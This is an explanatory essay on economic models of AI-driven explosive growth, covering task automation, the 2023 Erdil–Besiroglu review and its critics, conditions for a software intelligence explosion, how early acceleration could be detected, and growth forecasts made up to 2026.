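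If all workers instead move to the remaining 10% of tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour, and output rises another tenfold, to 100 times its original level. The table gives the maximum increase for other values, without and with this move.

| Tasks that AI cannot do | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 / 89 | 20 / 400 | 1,090 / 21,700 |
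| 10% | 3.2 / 32 | 10 / 100 | 215 / 2,150 |
| 25% | 2 / 8 | 4 / 16 | 25 / 102 |

These are increases in the level of output, so their effect on the growth rate depends on how long they take. A tenfold increase means average growth of 30% a year only if it takes less than nine years, and a hundredfold increase only if it takes less than 18.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. Those estimates describe an economy in which machines and people have long coexisted, and may not apply to the last few tasks that machines cannot do. Hospitals can replace some nurses with equipment, but if the law requires a doctor's signature, equipment cannot replace it. The table also assumes an unlimited supply of AI on every automated task. If AI raises the input to each task only tenfold, output rises at most tenfold even with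 full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the United States employs.

Growth also depends on the timing of automation. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move to the remaining tasks, output is proportional to 1/f², where f is the fraction of tasks left to people. If AI takes over 1% of the original tasks every year, output grows by 2% in the first year, by 4% when half the tasks are left and by 23% when a tenth are left. Growth passes 30% when about 8% are left. If AI instead takes over 2% of the *remaining* tasks every year, growth stays at about 4%. Aghion and colleagues' steady growth and Erdil and Besiroglu's late explosion thus come from nearly the same model. They differ over whether automation slows down as the easy tasks run out, which growth theory cannot settle.

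### The arguments in the 2023 review

Erdil and Besiroglu consider three reasons to expect explosive growth. They give the most weight to increasing returns, the feedback derived above. They also argue that extensive automation within about a decade would raise output enough to produce explosive growth for a time, even if people still did some tasks. They consider this argument less reliable because nobody knows what fraction of tasks would remain or how long automation would take.

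Their other argument needs no technological progress at all. If AI workers are cheap, investing in them can multiply the workforce quickly. With technology fixed at its recent US level and labour making up 70% of inputs, they calculate that

growth rate = 1,262·s·c^(−0.7)

where s is the share of output that people invest and c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one worker's job. They put c at $15,000 by combining 2023 hardware prices with an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second. Investing 20% of output then gives growth of 30% a year.

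The result is sensitive to that guess about the brain. At 10^16 operations a second, c is $150,000 and growth is only 6%. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. But the $15,000 excludes robots, and an industrial welding robot alone cost about $100,000. Chips also wear out, but Erdil and Besiroglu ignore depreciation in their main calculation, although they assume in their hardware estimate that chips last three years. They acknowledge that losses of about 30% a year would require investing 40% of output, as some East Asian countries have done.

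AI workers also differ from additional people in that they don't consume. Doubling the population can double output without changing what each person consumes. If the number of humans stays the same, each person must consume or invest far more for output to multiply. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI cannot speed up research, but they note that raising everyone to the living standards of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times without new technology.

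They then assess nine objections and give a rough probability that each would prevent explosive growth if AI could do most or all work.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Lasting worldwide limits are hard to enforce | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold | 10–33% |
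| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks add the most output | 10–33% |
| AI does not reliably do what people want | People would have to keep many tasks | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the growth | Past errors were small and unsystematic | 10–33% |
| Research gets much harder | More AI workers raise output without new ideas | 1–10% |
| People prefer human workers | Only some services depend on this | 1–10% |
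| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | They did not make labour accumulable | 1–10% |
| The laws of physics limit output | Those limits are still far away | 1–10% |

On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu point to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s, it banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got around the bans, and Parliament repealed them in the 1840s. This example shows how hard it is for one country to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence on whether governments can restrict a technology at home, for example by requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu recognise that such rules would create the kind of bottleneck shown in the table above.

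They estimate that the physical room for growth is large but finite. About 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, and humans use roughly a thousandth as much energy as reaches the earth in sunlight. If output could grow a hundredfold before land ran short, growth of 30% a year could continue for less than 18 years, which would still count as explosive. They also calculate a base rate for meeting new limits. Since farming began, growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 and has met one new limit, human population growth. A standard rule for estimating probabilities from few cases then gives a 40% chance of meeting another limit before growth becomes ten times faster. They settle on a lower figure because they find no specific resource that would run out early enough to prevent this speed-up.

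Slow investment seems a more serious problem than the review suggests. It adds a delay between the decision to invest and the finished capital, and concludes that a few years' delay reduces growth only slightly, but solving its equations gives larger effects. If growth would be 30% a year without delays, an average delay of one year reduces it to 24% and three years to 19%. Growth without delays would have to be 57% to reach 30% with a three-year delay. Faster investment may be possible. The review points out that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached about 15%, but China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

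A preference for human workers can also leave some tasks with people. Chess programs beat every human player, but audiences still pay to watch humans. Erdil and Besiroglu think that 5–10% of tasks might have value only if humans do them, and that the elasticity is about 0.7. Output could then rise more than a thousandfold. On their pessimistic assumptions, with 25% of tasks and an elasticity of a third, it could rise only eightfold. They consider an eightfold rise within a decade enough for explosive growth, though growth would average 30% a year only if the rise took less than eight years.

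Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary from Epoch AI, the research group where they worked, puts the odds at perhaps slightly better than even. Their separate estimates for the nine objections fit this conclusion only loosely. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevents explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%, and about 24% using the middle of each range. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent, because very capable AI would overcome many bottlenecks at once. This argument is reasonable, but much of the final figure depends on it.

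### Diminishing returns

Samuel Hammond criticised the review in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He says explosive growth follows trivially from assuming that output is proportional to capital. If the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1, each addition to capital adds less output than the last, and growth eventually slows. He gives the example of Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers keeps the value of one more worker very low.

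Hammond is right that if technology is fixed, any fixed input, however small, eventually stops growth. But once output also funds research, the exponent doesn't have to be exactly 1, only greater than 1 − λ/β, which is about 0.68 on the US estimate. Qatar's migrants are one input growing faster than the others, whereas in the models workers, machines and buildings grow together, so diminishing returns depend on what remains fixed, which is ρ.

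Hammond also argues that ideas are getting harder to find, but the returns ratio of 0.32 already accounts for this because it comes from the study that found a 41-fold fall in US research productivity. His stronger claim is that the ratio will fall from 0.32 towards zero without a major breakthrough. If natural resources are the only fixed input, growth would stop accelerating once β passed the limit of 10 in Roodman's condition. Nothing rules this out, and modern estimates of β are already well above Roodman's long-run figure, though researchers measured the two differently.

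AI could also change the ratio in the other direction. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) raises the possibility that AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work and direct their efforts better, which would lower β and raise λ. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that cheap AI workers could produce explosive growth for a time even if research stalled completely.

Hammond also questions whether more researchers speed up progress across a whole economy. A pizzeria can invest its profits in making pizza more efficiently, but customers eventually tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and a better pizza oven may not help anyone make hamburgers. In growth theories built on this idea, a larger economy spreads its research over more kinds of product, so progress on each kind does not speed up. Trammell notes in *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* that researchers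 in the effective altruism movement, who have written much about AI and growth, have almost always used semi-endogenous models instead. Agreement among their forecasts therefore partly reflects their shared choice of theory.

### What AI would restore and what would differ

AI workers would let the economy again turn extra output into more workers who produce ideas, and human births would no longer limit how fast that workforce grows. Using typical estimates, Erdil and Besiroglu put long-run growth in semi-endogenous models at about 1.5 times population growth, but their equations give 2.4 times, because output must grow as fast as capital in a steady state. Even if population grew at 2% a year, the fastest the world has seen, these multiples would limit output growth to between 3% and 5%. Factories that make chips and robots have no such biological limit, though they take years to build.

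AI labour might not restore the old rate of acceleration. On Roodman's fit, each doubling of output raised the growth rate by 46%. With natural resources fixed and a β of 3.1, each doubling would raise it by only 13%. Karnofsky reasoned that copying people would restore the historical acceleration, and loosely inferred from Roodman's model that the economy would reach infinite size in the next century. That follows only if ideas are about as easy to find as they were over the past 12,000 years. On modern estimates, growth could be much faster than today because AI workers multiply quickly, but it would accelerate less with each doubling than it did in farming societies.

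People were also general workers. An additional farmer could plough, cook, trade, raise children and occasionally improve a tool, so a larger population increased the labour available for every task. AI has to take over tasks one by one, and the ones it cannot do limit total output. This is why the feedback restarts in these models only if AI replaces people almost completely, whereas population growth was enough in Kremer's model.

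In Kremer's model, population growth absorbed nearly all the extra output. AI workers need electricity and new chips but no share of consumption, so output per person could rise enormously, although the models do not determine who would receive the gains. The old feedback also operated whether or not anyone wanted a larger economy, because better-fed families had more surviving children. AI workers multiply only if companies and governments choose to keep paying for them.

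## Whether automated AI research would grow hyperbolically, 2025 and 2026

A company that makes its AI software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI workers on the chips it already owns. If those workers do the research that improves the software, they create a feedback loop that doesn't require new factories or growth in the wider economy. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used Kremer's equation for ideas to work out whether this smaller loop would produce hyperbolic growth. It could, but the condition is stricter than for an automated economy.

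The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which the policy research group GovAI posted in September 2026, uses the term for feedback that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Alan Chan, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Automation is spreading fast at Anthropic, but the loop's effect once AI does all the research depends on how quickly that research runs into diminishing returns.

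### The condition for software alone

Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to A. With A in place of research effort N, Kremer's c·N^λ·A^(−β) becomes

growth rate of A = (a constant)·A^(λ−β)

This is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent B of λ − β, and B is above 0 only if

λ/β > 1

In Kremer's farming economy, the returns ratio λ/β only had to exceed land's share of output. The threshold is higher for the software loop because better software is the only source of additional workers. The ratio for the US economy as a whole is about 0.32, less than a third of that threshold. The argument for an explosion therefore depends on research being much more productive in AI software than in the average field.

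In semi-endogenous growth theory, steady technological growth is λ/β times the growth of research effort, so dividing the first growth rate by the second gives a simple estimate of the ratio. If software efficiency doubled 1.4 times while research effort doubled once, λ/β would be 1.4. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges were wide and included values below 1. Ho and Whitfill also thought the available measures of research inputs and outputs were very imperfect.

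Chan and colleagues relied on research of this kind. Their central estimates for three subfields of AI run from about 1.2 to 1.9, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (Dong 2026). *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues 2026) reports that Chan and colleagues used a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 for their main calculation. These values give a returns ratio of 1.39 and a B of 0.39.

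A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research effort multiplies the flow of ideas by 2.6, whereas semi-endogenous models of AI research usually set λ at 1 or below. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, the ratio of λ to β would be 0.99 and growth would not be hyperbolic. But a steady historical trend determines only the ratio, so lowering λ means lowering β too. If the ratio really is 1.39, a λ of 1 implies a β of 0.72. Growth is still hyperbolic, but B falls to 0.28 and the explosion takes longer.

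### Seventeen months

Chan and colleagues started from a doubling time of 4.5 months for software efficiency. That is a growth rate of ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 a month, and the usual rule gives

1/(B·g) = 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months

The wait is counted from when AI takes over all the research, not from 2026. Chan and colleagues calculated seventeen months slightly differently, by assuming that each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6, and the first nine together take 17.3. By then, software is 512 times as efficient as at the start and progress is about eleven times as fast. The infinitely many doublings that remain would take another 1.7 months in total. The two methods give different times because in the smooth equation progress already accelerates during the first doubling, which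 therefore takes 3.9 months instead of 4.5.

The authors do not take the infinity literally, and note that physical limits must eventually push λ/β below 1. They claim that progress could become about ten times as fast within a year and a half, so that a year's worth of advances at today's pace would take five weeks.

The table shows how the date changes with λ and β when the initial growth rate stays the same.

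| Case | λ | β | λ/β | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values used by Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 |
| Same ratio, no gain from working in larger numbers | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 |
| Ratio just above the threshold | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 64 |
| High ratio | 2.11 | 1.01 | 2.09 | 6 |
| Low ratio | 0.73 | 1.01 | 0.73 | never |
| US economy | 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | never |

The high and low ratios are the ends of a 90% interval from one of the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, so the evidence is compatible with a singularity in six months and with none at all. Li and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to that interval, which gives a 74% chance that λ/β exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait for a singularity is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because the wait grows without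 limit as the ratio falls towards 1. Li and colleagues chose the distribution for illustration, and these results are no more reliable than the interval it was fitted to.

### When several loops feed one another

Better chips also increase the AI workforce, and AI can help design them. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek study feedback loops in networks of innovation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They consider AI that does research as well as a person, and let A stand for its computational efficiency. Ord points out that this avoids having to measure intelligence, which is very difficult.

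Kremer's equation, applied to two technologies at once, shows how such loops combine. Let S be the efficiency of software and H the computing power that a dollar buys. With fixed spending on chips, the AI workforce is proportional to S·H, so

growth rate of S = a·(S·H)^λ₁·S^(−β₁)

growth rate of H = b·(S·H)^λ₂·H^(−β₂)

On the borderline between slowing down and speeding up, both growth rates are constant. Suppose hardware then improves m times as fast as software. The workforce grows 1 + m times as fast as software, so the first equation requires λ₁(1 + m) = β₁ and the second λ₂(1 + m) = β₂·m. The returns ratios are therefore 1/(1 + m) for software and m/(1 + m) for hardware, and they add up to 1. Above the borderline,

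λ₁/β₁ + λ₂/β₂ > 1

and growth is hyperbolic. Two loops that would each fizzle out alone can thus explode together. If the ratio for software is only 0.73, the low end of the interval above, a ratio of 0.28 for hardware is enough.

The wider economy adds a third loop if more AI workers earn more money to spend on chips. Suppose each doubling of the AI workforce raises this spending by 15%. The two ratios then need to add up to only 0.8, because 15% is about a fifth of a doubling. But each added loop is slower than the last. A lab can change its software in days or weeks, while new chip factories take years. The borderline condition does not determine how long an explosion would take.

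Li and colleagues show that diverting a constant share of AI workers from AI research, for instance to check the safety of new systems, only postpones the singularity. If half are diverted, it arrives after about 44 months instead of 16.65. Diverting a share that grows with capability can prevent the singularity altogether. On the central estimates, growth would stay exponential if 47% of the workforce were diverted when software is ten times as capable as at the start, and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable. They add that this slower growth would not guarantee that oversight keeps up, since research on oversight has its own diminishing returns.

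### The minimum time for each round

In the smooth equation, every improvement speeds up research as soon as it is discovered. A real lab must first train, test and deploy a new model. Ord calls the length of one round of this feedback loop the generation time, and shows that there can be no singularity if the generation time always stays above some positive minimum. Only a finite number of rounds can then happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at every date however large the gains become.

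His clearest example is a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster and needs two years to double their speed. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new chip. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years. After that, speed doubles every three months, so computers are 32 times as fast after four years and 512 times as fast after five. This growth is extremely fast but only exponential. The singularity depended entirely on the rounds becoming shorter, since the gain from each round was the same throughout.

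Growth can also keep accelerating with rounds of fixed length if the gain per round rises. Roodman's whiteboard economy, for example, grows faster with each generation but never becomes infinite, because it takes only one step per generation. Li and colleagues found the same kind of growth when they added a fixed delay to the software loop, so that better software adds to the research workforce only after a few months. With a three-month delay and a returns ratio of 1.39, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a hundredfold improvement becomes 10,000-fold in 6.4 months and 100-million-fold in another 6.4. The result assumes that the delay applies to all of the feedback.

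A singularity remains possible if generation times shrink fast enough that their total is finite. Generations lasting 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit. Ord notes that it is enough for the nth generation to take 1/n^1.01 of a year instead of 1/n, even if each generation adds only 1/n to capability.

That example also shows how little the singularity can matter in practice. If the first round takes a year and capability starts at 1, capability becomes infinite after about a century but is only a little above 3 after 25 months. Ord compares this with a process whose rounds shrink as 1/n and multiply capability, A, by 2^A each time. Its capability never becomes infinite, but after 25 months it is a number with 620 digits, so the absence of a singularity is not reassuring for anyone planning for the next few years.

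According to Ord, a round of improvement could take decades if it requires a successor to today's chip-printing machines, months if it requires training a new model, or seconds if it only changes the software around a model. The fastest rounds affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements if the slower parts stay the same. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about the slower parts. They argue that training could keep getting faster as progress accelerates, because algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. Ord agrees that algorithmic improvements can shorten training but expects training times to reach a minimum.

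He therefore thinks an explosion could go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a rate set by human researchers. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over and rounds become shorter. If rounds reach a minimum length and each still brings a similar percentage gain, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability approaches some ceiling. A hyperbola might fit the second phase well but not what follows.

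Limited computing power for experiments could end the acceleration sooner. Under one formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With a β of 1.01, ideas would then become harder to find, and progress would return to its original pace once software had improved about 29-fold.

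### How early anyone could tell

Chance makes the date of an explosion less certain, even if λ and β are known exactly. Li and colleagues replaced smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random moments. Each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor, and they arrive at an average rate proportional to capability raised to the power λ − β. The threshold for an explosion is still a returns ratio of 1, but its date becomes a probability distribution. The width of that distribution depends on whether progress consists of many small improvements or a few large ones.

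They also asked how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. The observer in their test knows the initial rate of improvement and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer decides once, with at most a 5% chance of each kind of error. The table uses the central estimates and gives all times in months.

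| Each improvement raises capability by | Average date of explosion | 90% range | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If each improvement is a doubling, steady growth produces one every 4.5 months on average. Under acceleration, the third doubling takes 2.6 months on average and the ninth about half a month. But individual waits vary a great deal. The third doubling has a 63% chance of arriving within 2.6 months under acceleration and a 44% chance under steady growth, so an early arrival is very weak evidence of acceleration. The ninth has a 63% chance of arriving within half a month under acceleration and an 11% chance under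 steady growth. An observer needs the whole series of nine to have enough evidence to distinguish the two cases, and by then fewer than two months remain on average.

For small improvements, the number needed is approximately

3.19/ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = (λ − β)·ln(1 + h)

and h is the size of one improvement, so 0.01 for 1%. In that case ℓ is 0.0039 and the formula gives 129, close to the exact answer of 130. The quantity ℓ measures how much each improvement speeds up the next. The difference between the two hypotheses builds up with every improvement, so an observer who watches twice as many gets about eight times as much evidence.

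Li and colleagues' calculations suggest, but do not prove, that real observers who did not know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough. Nor can anyone count improvements in this sense. Companies report figures more like OpenAI's 3.1 days of work by coding agents for every human working day in mid-August 2026, which does not measure effective research effort, let alone λ/β. Ord adds that returns measured over a limited range cannot show whether progress will eventually explode, because they may rise or fall later, and better data would not solve this problem.

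In the random model with doubling-sized improvements, the time left before the explosion is on average 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and its relative uncertainty never shrinks as the explosion approaches. Preparation for a safety measure that takes twelve months must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of finishing in time. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the doubling time is already 4.5 months at the start, so preparation would have to begin before AI took over the research. Among other measures, they recommend embedding auditors in AI companies and requiring the companies to report how far they have automated their research and how fast AI is progressing.

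### AI capability and world output

The A in these models measures how much work AI software gets out of a given amount of computing, not GWP. Ord says that "labour explosion" would be a more precise name for its growth than "intelligence explosion". A system could come to need far less computing to run without learning to do anything new. For example, some tasks have no clear test of whether an answer is good, and present training methods might not teach AI to do them well even with unlimited computing power.

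Some measures of capability can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If a system fails once in 100 tasks, then once in 1,000, then never, its average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while its success rate only rises from 99% to 100%. Ord thinks this applies to a widely used measure from the research organisation METR, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The shape of growth also depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent, which contain the same information, have risen exponentially. World output has a conventional unit, so growth of 30% a year has a more definite meaning.

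Suppose software became 512 times as efficient in 17 months, as in the calculation above, and that AI workers could replace human workers perfectly. If AI workers initially did as much work as 1% of the human workforce, they would end up doing five times as much as all humans. With labour's exponent at 0.7 and everything else fixed, output would rise about 3.5-fold. If they started at 0.01%, the same efficiency gain would raise output by less than 4%. Tasks that AI could not do would make both increases smaller. World output could therefore keep growing at its usual rate for much of a software explosion, so it would be a poor early warning of one.

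Output could also grow fast without a software explosion. With λ/β at 0.32, the software loop by itself would slow down, but an economy in which AI did all the work could still grow hyperbolically by building more chips and robots.

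## Forecasts of AI-driven growth and the growth observed so far, 2021 to 2026

Forecasters usually treat the long-run record as a reason to assign some probability to unprecedented growth rates. Few extend the hyperbola to 2047. Davidson's 2021 report is the clearest example of the usual approach. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI, and so of world growth of 20–30% a year, at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson examined whether economics gave a strong reason to rule out such growth.

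### The standard, explosive and ignorance stories

Davidson's "standard story" starts from the richest countries, where income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. World output should grow slightly faster, because population is still rising and poorer countries are catching up. He treats forecasts of 4% a year, or of a marked slowdown, as versions of the same story. The story is not based on growth before the nineteenth century.

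The "explosive growth story" relies on output data from the other ten thousand years. Extending the hyperbola, or one of several other simple curves that fit the data, gives 30% growth within a few decades.

The "ignorance story" is based on the fact that growth has sped up a great deal before and nobody fully understands why. Someone who reasons this way cannot predict when growth might speed up again, but does not treat 120 years of steady growth as proof that it cannot. Garfinkel's doubts about ancient data do not undermine this argument, because the acceleration after 1500 is enough to support it. However, the argument is too vague to show whether the chance of explosive growth is 2% or 40%.

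Economic theory leaves a wide range of growth forecasts open. Most of the papers Davidson found that project world output to 2100 assume that technology improves at a constant rate, so they are not independent evidence for steady growth. Semi-endogenous models explain steady growth, but they also allow a slowdown or, if AI takes over most work, explosive growth. Davidson concluded that stagnation and explosive growth were both plausible this century.

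The experts he could find were much more confident. In a survey about growth to 2100, their average forecast for growth in world income per person was 2.1% a year, and all of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. They rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. But the survey gave them growth rates only for 1900–2000, did not mention advanced AI and included no question about explosive growth. Their answers are therefore poor evidence about what AI could do, though they are good evidence of how economists extrapolate from twentieth-century growth.

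Davidson called explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu report his probability as 30%, conditional on suitably advanced AI arriving. Cotra's is far higher, at 80%, without that condition. Davidson and Cotra were colleagues who knew the same growth record, so most of the difference must come from other beliefs.

Besides citing past changes in growth, Karnofsky made an argument about the burden of proof that doesn't rely on ancient data. At 2% growth a year, output after 8,200 years would be about 3 × 10^70 times as large as today, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Steady growth must therefore end within 8,200 years, which is less time than people have farmed. The arithmetic is right, but it barely helps predict when growth will change, because that could happen at any time in those 82 centuries. Steady growth could also end with a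 slowdown.

### Mixing a hyperbola with a 3% forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a weight w to the hyperbolic model and the rest to a standard forecast of 2–3% growth. The chance of 30% growth by 2050 is then

w·h + (1 − w)·s

where h is the chance of it under the hyperbola and s the chance under the standard forecast. With ordinary booms and recessions, s is practically zero.

The estimate of h starts from Davidson's median date of 2043 for 30% growth in Roodman's original model. World output in 2026 has only reached about the level that the smooth curve predicted for 2022, so restarting the curve from today's output delays that date by about four years, to 2047. A rough calculation from the spread of Roodman's random paths then puts h at about 70%.

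| Weight on the hyperbola | Chance of 30% growth by 2050 | Chance if the weight dates from 2019 and growth since then counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 35% | 6.4% |

In the middle column, even a small weight decides the answer, because the standard forecast contributes nothing. This is how someone who thinks the hyperbola is probably wrong can still take explosive growth seriously. (The result is a probability and should not be turned into an average growth rate. Nine parts of 3% and one part of 30% average 5.7%, which neither model predicts.)

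The last column shows that a forecast of 3% a year made in 2019 would have been almost exactly right about output in 2026. About one in six of Roodman's random paths grew this little or less, and most ended up much higher. If errors around the 3% forecast are typically two percentage points a year, the observed output was about ten times as probable under that forecast as under the hyperbola, so the odds on the hyperbola should fall tenfold. The odds on a version of the hyperbola with more realistic shocks would fall even further.

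For anyone who expects AI to cause the acceleration, the calculation should multiply the chance that AI becomes able to do nearly all work by the chance that explosive growth follows if it does, rather than rely on a hyperbola fitted to past output. On Davidson's account, the feedback from output to inventors broke around 1880, and AI has not yet restored it. Slow growth since 2019 is also what we would expect on that account.

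Estimates of the second number vary widely. In Asterisk's 2023 debate, Besiroglu put it at 65%, while the economist Matt Clancy put it at 10–20%, with most of that probability near the low end of explosive growth. Davidson's 30% and the even odds in the review by Erdil and Besiroglu lie between them. If the chance of such AI by 2040 were 40%, these estimates would give a combined probability of 4% to 26%. That range is an upper limit on the chance of explosive growth by 2050, because the explosion could come after that date. The long record affects this calculation only as one historical example of the feedback at work, and seven years of ordinary growth hardly change it.

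### What forecasters expect now

Published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The highest estimates tend to come from people who work in AI. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, quotes several of them, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) quotes Elon Musk and an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon.

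Two efforts are more systematic. *What will our economic future look like?* presents a model of the US economy in 2030 built by Anthropic's economics team. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The table also includes a forecast by the economist Gad Levanon, taken from EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

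| Forecaster | Growth per year | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Double digits, then possibly triple digits | By about mid-2027, then within about five years |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Could be 30% or more | The decade ahead |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Could be 10–15% | No date |
| Anthropic, extreme scenario | 15.4% | US, 2030 |
| Anthropic, substantial scenario | 5.4% | US, 2030 |
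| Roon, OpenAI | Above 5% | US, 2027 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% as a baseline | Advanced economies, next 10–15 years |
| AI experts in the survey | 3.7%, then 5.3% | US, 2025–29 and 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
| Superforecasters in the survey | 3.7%, then 4.0% | Same |
| Economists in the survey | 3.3%, then 3.5% | Same |
| Gad Levanon | 3–4% | US, to 2031, without a recession |
| Anthropic, modest scenario | 2.4% | US, 2030 |
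| All groups in the survey | 2.4–2.5%, then 2.5–3.0% | US, 2025–29 and 2045–49, all things considered |

Several of the high figures are claims about what could happen, with no probability attached. Some are also vague. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year. The phrase could also mean two doublings over the decade, which would need only 15% a year.

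Anthropic's scenarios put US output in 2030 at $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI. The yearly rates in the table come from economist Diane Coyle's summary in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) and describe growth late in the period. If output without AI grows by 2% a year, the extreme scenario implies average growth of about 9% a year between 2026 and 2030.

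AI does 4% of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The extreme scenario probably requires AI that improves itself and employers who adopt it quickly. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) say in the technical report, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, that the extreme scenario is closest to other models of growth driven by human-level AI and to narratives such as *AI 2027*. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought it was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also leaves out highly capable robots.

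Even the extreme scenario falls short of explosive growth as Davidson defines it, because it covers only one country. The United States produces roughly 15% of world output at purchasing-power parity. If its output grew by 15.4% while the rest of the world's grew by 3%, world output would grow by about 5%.

The survey's most surprising result is that its economists would change their growth forecasts little if AI advanced rapidly. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this a 14% chance. If it happened, their median forecast for growth up to 2029 would rise by less than one percentage point. Going by these answers, news of faster AI progress since the survey closed in February 2026 should not have changed the typical economist's growth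 forecast much.

The experts disagreed considerably, which the median forecasts do not show. In the rapid-progress scenario, the typical AI expert gave a range of 2.3% to 9.3% for growth in the late 2040s, and some forecast well above 10%. Karger and colleagues capped answers at 10% when they combined the experts' full probability distributions, so the combined results cannot show how much probability the experts put on growth of 15% or 30%.

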